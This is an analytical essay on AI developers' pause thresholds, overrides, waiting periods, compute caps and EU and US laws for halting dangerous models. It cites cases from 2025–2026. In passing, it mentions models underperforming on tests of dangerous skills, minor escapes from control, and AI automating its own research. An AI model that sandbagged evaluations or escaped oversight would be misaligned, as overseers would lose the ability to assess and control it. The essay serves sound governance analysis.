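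Anthropic's policy doesn't specify what should happen next. It leaves the managers in charge at the time to decide what result would make the company stop. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He warned that a simple extrapolation leaves less than a year before AI systems can fully automate their own improvement, and Cotra drew a similar conclusion. They may be wrong, since such extrapolations often fail. But if they are even roughly right, Anthropic needs to know now what result would make it stop.

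### Why one threshold stopped work and the other did not

The two companies used different burdens of proof. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, while Anthropic declared its research threshold met only when it expected the doubling to happen. Anthropic would have had to declare the threshold met in August under OpenAI's standard, because it had described a doubling as plausible in its private report. If OpenAI had used Anthropic's standard, it might have waited until September, when it believed Astra was Critical, and left the model in weaker environments for another three weeks.

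The remedies also differed, and a threshold is much easier to obey when it leads to a repair than when it leads to an open-ended halt. OpenAI's engineers knew how to isolate a network and encrypt a file, so they could expect the pause to end within weeks. Nobody knows how to make very rapid AI research safe that quickly. The obvious way to reduce the risk would be to do less of this research, but Anthropic would then give up the advantage it had spent years building.

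This table lists the main cases. In every one, the company itself decided when it could go on.

| Case | Did a published threshold apply? | What stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Yes | Nothing |
| OpenAI's High biology rating, summer 2025 | Yes | Nothing |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | General release |
| OpenAI's long-running model, summer 2026 | No | Internal use |
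| OpenAI after Hugging Face, July and August 2026 | No | Some training, for two weeks or more |
| Anthropic after its own incidents, summer 2026 | No | Some training, for several weeks |
| Astra, August 2026 | Yes | Some internal work; release 27 days after the finding |
| OpenAI's configuration error, September 2026 | No | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No | Release |
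| Anthropic's research threshold, November 2026 | Yes | Nothing |

One threshold in four led to a halt, compared with all six other cases. This doesn't show that incidents are more likely than thresholds to stop work, since the six cases are on the list only because something stopped. If a company had carried on after a bad test result or a minor escape, the public would probably never have heard about it.

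### What a few self-reported cases can show

These cases show that leading developers will sometimes slow down. OpenAI paused training while its losses were growing and a competitor was pulling ahead, and it dropped a model that was weeks from launch. Anthropic also paused. Before 2026, it was reasonable to doubt that either company would do this.

Outsiders can't calculate how often companies obey their thresholds, because they would need to know every occasion on which a model reached one, including those the company didn't declare. Anthropic's figure of 1.97 shows how a threshold can stay officially uncrossed for months. If METR hadn't seen the private report, the August statement would have looked like a routine negative result.

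The companies' motives are also hard to establish. Some online commentators quoted by Liu suspected that "paused for safety" might become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Nolan noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. If a short pause improves a company's reputation with investors or regulators, the company may be giving up less than it appears to, and the pause would be weak evidence of what it would do when acting safely could only hurt its business.

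Timing makes the Astra case harder to interpret as evidence for the framework. OpenAI made the finding only weeks after the Hugging Face incident, when managers were already worried about security and engineers were rebuilding the research environment. The framework may have caused the pause on Astra, or OpenAI might have paused without it. A similar finding in a year without a security incident would be a much better test.

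On the day a halt begins, a developer could publish what it has stopped, what result would allow it to restart, and who outside the company will confirm that result. This would make the next case more informative without revealing any secrets. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, made a similar point to Nolan, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI gave no start date for its August halt, set a vague restart condition in September, and announced the restart three weeks late.

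Every training halt of known length ended within weeks, and the companies could fix enough of the problem in that time to justify resuming. None of these companies had to keep a finished model off the market for a year while a competitor sold a similar one.

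## Making a commitment hold when it becomes costly

A developer that halts training for two weeks to repair its network loses much less than one that keeps a finished model off the market for a year. Companies are therefore most tempted to abandon the promises that would matter most. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best plan when a government announces it may no longer be the best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it says it will never put up dams there. People build houses there anyway because they know that once the plain is full of them, dams will cost less than floods and the government will build the dams.

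A promise to pause has the same weakness. The developer benefits right away, because cautious researchers become more willing to work there and legislators worry less. Keeping the promise becomes expensive years later, when a model is ready to sell. The developer can then break it and still keep most of those benefits.

### Two developers who would each pause if the other did

Suppose two developers each have a model that has reached a dangerous threshold. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the first developer in billions of dollars, including a dollar value for a lower chance of catastrophe. The second developer's values mirror these.

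| | The second developer pauses | The second developer continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first developer pauses | 4 | 0 |
| The first developer continues | 3 | 2 |

Each developer does better by matching the other's choice to pause or continue. Both would rather pause together than race, but a developer should expect to do better by pausing only if it is more than two-thirds sure the other will pause too. If each is only 60 percent sure, pausing is worth $2.4 billion on average and continuing $2.6 billion, so both continue.

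Now suppose that models have become more profitable since the two developers promised to pause, and getting ahead of a paused rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Each developer now does better by continuing, whether or not the other pauses. Both therefore continue and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by pausing, even if both promised sincerely.

A penalty for breaking the promise could fix this. If it exceeds $1 billion, each developer prefers to pause as long as the other does. If it exceeds $2 billion, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. The safety frameworks impose no fines, so a developer that breaks a promise in one faces only embarrassment and lost trust. But a penalty above $2 billion would also make a careful company stop even if a careless one carried on. The disagreement over Anthropic's dropped pause commitment is largely about whether stopping in that situation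 would make the world safer.

### The dispute over Anthropic's dropped commitment

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite that removed the promise in February 2026. The company argues that one careful developer can't contain the danger alone. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also thinks a company in the lead has more credibility when it proposes that everyone slow down.

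Karnofsky's second argument is that if a company must stop once it declares a threshold met, the people who assess the model have a reason to find that it falls just short. He believes Anthropic's old policy distorted its risk assessments in this way. He also objects that the company based its requirements on what would keep the risk low, without asking what its staff could achieve in time. Protecting model weights from a determined state, for example, might require years of delay. He thinks targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He accepts that it could sometimes be right for one company to pause alone, but doubts that anyone can specify the circumstances well enough in advance.

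Two researchers at GovAI at first disliked the change because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after comparing three options: Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use its escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third because using the clause would have given the company a reason to claim that its models added little marginal risk. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adopting Anthropic's new reports.

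They also found that Anthropic had broadened the exception for careless rivals in version 2. In 2023, it had covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

Critics say that Anthropic broke a promise, and thezvi gathers their evidence. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and accused them of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Hubinger has since replied that he was describing what the conditions were and had not said they would never change. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still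 face consequences for breaking its word.

Events since February let us test some of these claims. If the threat of a pause had been the main reason for reluctance to declare thresholds met, Anthropic should have declared them more quickly once the threat was gone. Yet it declared its research threshold met only in November, months after METR thought Anthropic might have crossed it, while OpenAI, whose framework still required safeguards during development, published its suspicion about Astra within a day. OpenAI may have been quicker because its engineers knew how to meet the requirement. This supports Karnofsky's point about achievable targets better than his point about honesty, although two cases are too few to settle either.

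The argument about competition also looks weaker than it did, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training on their own in 2026 and remained among the leaders. But these pauses lasted only weeks, and Karnofsky's argument is mainly about longer ones.

The text of the policy counts against the critics, because it always allowed Anthropic to revise the policy and mentioned competitors in a footnote. But the footnote also shows that Anthropic foresaw the pressure that later led it to drop the promise. Kydland and Prescott's theory describes this kind of reversal, where the temptation is predictable from the start. Anthropic seems to have broken a promise and replaced it with a more accurate description of what it would do. As thezvi acknowledges, announcing this in advance was better than quietly changing the policy just before a release.

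A company could make its commitments more believable by requiring a delay before it weakens a rule. For example, a stricter rule could take effect immediately, but a looser one only after 180 days' public notice. Managers who disliked a test result in March couldn't use a new rule to get around it before September. The company would sometimes have to keep a bad rule for six months, and it would need to protect the notice period from amendment, perhaps by giving an outside body a vote on changes to it.

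### Overrides and the Challenger launches

Every rule needs a way to handle cases its designers didn't foresee, and an override at least leaves the rule in place. But repeated overrides can leave a rule with no effect, as NASA found with the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the rockets' joints. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that hot gas had burned through one ring and damaged its backup. In July, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which barred the shuttle from flying until somebody had either fixed the problem or formally justified flying with it.

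Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived the constraint for every flight that followed. Six of those flights landed safely, but the seventh, Challenger, broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that no system had required all levels of management to consider launch constraints and waivers. The officials who made the final launch decision didn't know the recent history of the O-rings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed procedure, but that with each safe flight they came to see a little more damage as normal.

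Those six flights were weak evidence of safety. Even if each had carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, there would have been a 53 percent chance that all six succeeded. An AI developer that has released six models over its testers' objections without visible harm has similarly weak evidence that such releases are safe.

The invented developer could write its override like this:

> Only the chief executive may override a trigger. The override must name one model and one use, give reasons and an estimate of the risk, and include a statement from the staff who reported the finding. It lapses after 30 days. A second override for the same cause requires the board's approval. The company may not issue a third until an outside team confirms a repair. The company will publish the number of overrides every quarter.

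NASA had no limit on repeated overrides. An override of this kind is easy to write, but lawyers may remove any reasons that could embarrass the company in court. Managers can also avoid the procedure by deciding that the trigger was never met, as Silicon Valley Bank's managers did when they changed their assumptions. The override rule therefore works only if someone other than the managers reads the test results.

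The restart condition needs the same protection, because the pressure to resume grows with every week of lost revenue. If the company sets the condition before the halt, managers can't later settle for whatever the engineers have repaired. Setting it early also helps managers estimate how long a halt will last, which makes the original promise easier to keep. But a badly chosen condition could keep a harmless model out of use for months, and one that nobody knows how to meet will put the company under heavy pressure to abandon the whole rule.

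### Vetoes, evaluators, pay and staff reports

A board or trust with a veto can stop a chief executive who is tempted to launch a model. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have required its board to sign off on models above a certain capability level, and considers this a fairly small burden. The sign-off itself would add a few days' delay and take some of the directors' time. But directors depend on management for information, and despite their formal power, they may have to back down in a real confrontation. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him five days later after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Although that dispute wasn't about a test result, a board that blocked a profitable model could face the same threat from staff whose shares would lose value.

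Such a board would be in a stronger position if someone outside management had already confirmed the danger. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei's second essay.

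Evaluators working inside the company can notice a late test or a weakened safeguard much sooner than METR could in its review, which came out twelve weeks after the report it covered. In return, the company has to trust outsiders with commercially valuable secrets. The arrangement fails if the company can end the evaluators' access when they become inconvenient, or if they grow too friendly with the people they watch. A contract could guarantee them two years of access and the right to publish their conclusions, with a notice whenever the company removes something. Even then, they could only report a broken promise. Legal power does not guarantee timely action either, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had both legal powers and information but acted too late.

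Pay tied to compliance has to exceed what an executive would gain by breaking the commitment. Suppose an executive owns shares worth $200 million and expects a launch to raise their value by 5 percent, or $10 million. A $1 million bonus for following the safety framework wouldn't outweigh that gain. The company would have to withhold more than $10 million and release it several years later, and it might lose executives to rivals that paid without such conditions. Executives who are paid for a year without triggers will also try not to find any. It would be safer to reward work such as finishing tests on time and carrying out each required action within 48 hours.

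Staff often learn of a broken rule before the board or the evaluators do. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its policy, and it shares unredacted Risk Reports with its regular-clearance staff, so more people can compare the official account with what they have seen. Such a channel costs little to run, but using it can be risky. If only six people know about a test result, management can probably guess who reported it, and the reporter's own shares may lose value. Reports should go to the board and the embedded evaluators at the same time, so that no manager can quietly close the case.

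None of these devices changes what a rival does while the company is paused.

### Promises between competitors

In the two-developer example, a company that can see what its rival is doing can avoid pausing alone by promising to pause only if the rival does. That condition can be hard to meet in practice. Anthropic's current policy has conditional duties of this kind, but one careless competitor can release the company from them.

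Companies also often can't see what their rivals are doing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic may have paused at the same time without either reassuring the other, because Anthropic disclosed its halt only afterwards. A conditional promise would work better if each company reported the start and end of a halt to a shared evaluator within a day.

Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). He later took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get every leading developer to agree on one.

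OpenAI then made its own, more specific proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 under the names of Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

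OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. A model that always gave the right next word fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI measures it on its own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

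The measure is attractive because developers already calculate it, and a model probably can't underperform on it as easily as on a test of dangerous skills. But Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that each company uses its own code, so the scores can't be compared. He also warned that a limit on this first stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, that a limit based on loss alone wouldn't distinguish. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because OpenAI trained them differently after that stage.

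An outside evaluator could solve the comparison problem by testing every company's models on a collection of text it keeps secret. That wouldn't help with reinforcement learning, which needs a separate measure of the finished model. OpenAI intends to use perplexity alongside other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by the website ai-today.org.

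The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because OpenAI has publicly accepted that developers should have to justify going further. But competitors can't agree to a limit until OpenAI proposes a specific number.

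Amodei's plan has more detail on verification. His September essay proposes starting with embedded evaluators, who would let each company check that the others were keeping their promises. Next would come common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. His second essay turns to legislation and rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him, so nobody could tell whether he had kept that promise.

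In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives are making AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to go public. A leader that persuades everyone to slow down may keep its lead while giving up little. Karnofsky would answer that the leader also has the most to offer, because rivals have less reason to accept a slowdown proposed by a company that is losing. Both arguments are plausible, and both are good reasons to have someone other than the leader decide how fast everyone may go.

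### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement to hold back better products looks a lot like one. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

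The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something. A company may decide by itself to slow down, even after its rival has done so, and public speeches about pacing are weak evidence of a deal. But if the companies made a deal, calling it a safety measure might not protect them. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a group can't justify an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition is dangerous.

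The legal risk depends on how the commitment is designed. An agreement to run the same safety test probably carries little risk, because companies in many industries set common standards, and each developer would still decide when to release its products. An agreement that nobody will train a larger model before June is much closer to what the law forbids. A published promise to pause if a named rival does falls in between, since a court might see it as an invitation to collude.

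Amodei concedes in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Even so, a formal antitrust exemption could do harm if companies used it to discuss prices or keep out new competitors. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could at least settle which agreements are legally safe, such as sharing test methods or reporting a halt to a common evaluator.

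### Waiting periods and limits on research computing

All the rules so far depend on a test result that someone may dispute. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, would rather slow developers down without waiting for a test result. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises the popular idea that a developer should have to convince outside auditors that a model is safe and halt development if it can't.

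Westover first objects that a dangerous model creates risks even if a company never deploys it, because thieves could steal the company's training methods. Waiting until a model is nearly too dangerous also leaves little room for error. Westover then argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous. With so much money at stake, auditors would probably approve weak arguments, and companies would carry on as before.

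Two further objections concern incentives. The first is that rivals have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop at some future point, whereas a company that slows down now gives something up and so shows that it is serious. The second is that a company that must halt after bad results has a reason not to run tests in which its model might misbehave.

Some of these problems apply only to a narrow version of the idea. The hypothetical developer's rule already counts weak security as a reason to halt and treats an overdue test as a failed one. The objection about auditors is harder to answer, because a strict burden of proof depends on the people who apply it being strict, and the Astra case shows how quickly a company can satisfy itself that it has met the burden. Westover accepts that risk assessment should inform the pace of development. The AI Futures Project doesn't want every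 slowdown to depend on it.

A waiting period is one alternative. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that companies initially wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's 14-day experiment is a shorter, voluntary version.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how such a rule could operate. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the exact weights, and may use that version only for safety testing until the wait is over. Suppose it files the hash on 1 March and the wait is 60 days. Staff can start using the model on 30 April. If they retrain it on 20 April, the new version has a different hash and has to wait until 19 June. The auditor could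 allow early use of one named version in an emergency, for example to counter a harmful model that is already loose. Training could continue during the wait, partly because a rule that stopped it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

Checking whether a company has waited 60 days is easy, but the wait may have only a modest effect on progress. The table's estimates are from Lifland and, in the two rows on superintelligence, from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

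| Rule | Milestone | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
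| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. If the estimates are roughly right, the 60-day wait would gain much less time than the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for. It would still give testers two months to find problems before a company relied on the model for its research.

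Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a developer to make a model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Many more people could then look for faults. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, wants companies to use only publicly released models for their own research. This would close the gap between what companies have and what outsiders can examine, but it would give companies a strong reason to release dangerous models early. Under either rule, Anthropic would have had to release Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws, to everyone before using it for research.

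Limits on research computing would take effect faster than a waiting period. If a company uses 300,000 of its million chips for research on making models more capable, a new rule capping that research at 10 percent of its chips would force it to move 200,000 to other work immediately. A waiting period does less at first, but its effect grows as progress accelerates, because a two-month-old model is then further behind. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate the caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. They report that Hubinger prefers to block internal use, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessment.

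Both rules still leave room for dispute. Someone has to decide whether a new model is "significantly" more capable and therefore has to wait. A limit on research computing requires a definition of capability research, which is hard to write because some projects, such as teaching a model to catch its own mistakes, make it both safer and more useful. Still, an auditor can answer these questions with less information than a full safety argument requires, and companies can agree on the definitions before they know which model will be affected.

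A company could also combine a fixed waiting period with rules based on test results. Staff would wait at least 14 days before relying on any new model, even if it did well on the tests, and a bad result could extend the wait. If the tests missed a danger, staff would still have those two weeks to notice it.

Anthropic can probably keep to a 14-day wait even if its rivals don't. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be harder to keep to alone, because Lifland expects it to set back progress towards automated research by about two months, and Amodei believes the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that adopted the longer wait alone could lose most of its lead, so it would need its rivals to do the same or a government to require it of all of them.

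## Laws and outside bodies that can enforce the link

A developer that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promises not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, although it largely decides for itself what counts as unacceptable. Three US states have passed laws that hold large developers to the frameworks they publish. The US federal government has no such law, yet in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Congress is now considering who should have the power to force a withdrawal, and what they should have to prove before using it.

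### How the EU code gets from a scenario to a decision

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are severe harms on a large scale. The Act says little about how. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, supplied a method in the chapter on safety and security. A company that signs it agrees to work through these steps:

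1. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.
2. It writes scenarios that describe how the model could lead to each harm.
3. It tests the model, works out how each scenario might unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the results with acceptance criteria, leaving a safety margin. The criteria are normally measurable tiers of capability, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.
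5. It decides whether to continue developing, selling or using the model. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must deal with it before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model. It then assesses the risk again.

The scenario stays in use longer here than in most company frameworks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that work on scenarios should shape the design of the tests, and that companies should also consider evidence from after release.

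In the theft case, the hypothetical developer would describe the bribed employee and estimate how likely a theft is and how much harm it would do. It might have a tier for models that can guide more than 10 percent of novices, and accept such models only if hired attackers have failed to copy the weights. The developer has promised not to go ahead if the attackers succeed.

Under the UK's reverse stress test rule, a bank must likewise act when a risk exceeds a limit it chose. The EU's code is somewhat stricter because the developer has to justify its criteria, and the tiers must be measurable. The developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer, so a company with lenient tiers can launch the same day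 it sends the report.

### What a signature is worth

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, complaining that the measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

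Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies either way. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, while Meta, which has not signed, has to show compliance by other adequate means. If a signatory ignored its own tiers, the Commission would penalise it for breaking the Act, and the company would lose its easiest defence.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

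That last power matters because a fine alone may cost less than obeying. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If it expects a new model to bring in €200 million a month, it would rather pay the fine than accept a six-month delay. Defying a withdrawal order would be less attractive, because the developer would face further penalties and lose European customers anyway.

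So far the Commission has emphasised cooperation. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes an official who said the AI Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. In the same article, a European association of small technology companies complained that Europe had responded to the July intrusion at Hugging Face with silence. The Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old, so it's too early to judge how it will use them.

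The Act also covers only models that companies put on the EU market, so the Commission probably cannot act against a developer in California that uses a dangerous model purely for its own research.

### Holding companies to their own words

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they review their assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. Developers must comply with their frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

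This makes a voluntary trigger legally binding. Suppose a developer's published framework says it will stop using a model if hired attackers copy the weights, but the managers keep using it after the attackers succeed. Before 2026 they risked only embarrassment, but now the state can sue the company.

A second developer writes that it will "consider appropriate measures" after a failed security test. Its managers meet, consider some measures and change nothing. They have kept their promise, so the law is tougher on the first developer, whose promise was more useful.

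Fortune reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The unclear wording helped OpenAI defend the release, whichever side was right.

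Developers can also separate their voluntary commitments from those a state can enforce. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. California therefore may not be able to enforce even a firm commitment in the voluntary policy.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a first violation can cost $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without the ban that was closer to California's law.

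Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An audit should catch the managers who ignored the attackers, though perhaps a year late. It would do less about vague promises. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes this point about a similar audit that OpenAI proposed for federal law, which would check whether a company followed its own framework but not whether its public report was complete.

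None of the three laws sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop or requires approval before release. The fines are also small. OpenAI's reported revenue for the second quarter of 2026 works out to about $1 million every 20 minutes. A lawsuit might worry the company more than a fine, since the state could demand internal records.

One remedy is for the government to set a minimum that every framework must meet. California officials recommended state-set baseline standards in November 2026, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The EU's requirement for measurable tiers would be a good starting point. METR (2025) has already drafted a template that combines the EU code with SB 53 and has the developer compare its results with risk tiers before deciding whether to go ahead.

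### Federal action without a statute

An executive order in early June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

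Similarly, OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 but began with a small group of trusted partners because the government asked it to. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release.

Two years before the government used export rules, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) had listed them among its most promising existing powers in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They also thought that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation, and the events of June support this view. The government could stop a model very quickly, but it had published no threshold that outsiders could compare the model with and no condition for restarting it. In August, a group of senators asked for a statute, writing that companies and their customers needed to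 know "the rules of the road" (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors must check. Because the Accord is voluntary, a bad audit doesn't by itself stop a release.

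### Who could block a model, and on what proof

Three main bills were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had also circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. The table uses the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised.

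| Proposal | Who may block a model | What they need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for the first 45 days |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding approval | Nothing more, since every advanced model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A judgement that the model is unacceptably dangerous; models must also meet federal standards |
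| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to | Proof of a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

The burden of proof would have mattered a great deal for Astra. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. Under MONITOR, a regulator could presumably withhold approval until the company had better evidence. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary would have to find that a catastrophe was present or impending, which is hard to argue when the model is on isolated servers and its abilities are still uncertain. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have to persuade a judge that the model had the capability, before OpenAI's own experts knew whether it did.

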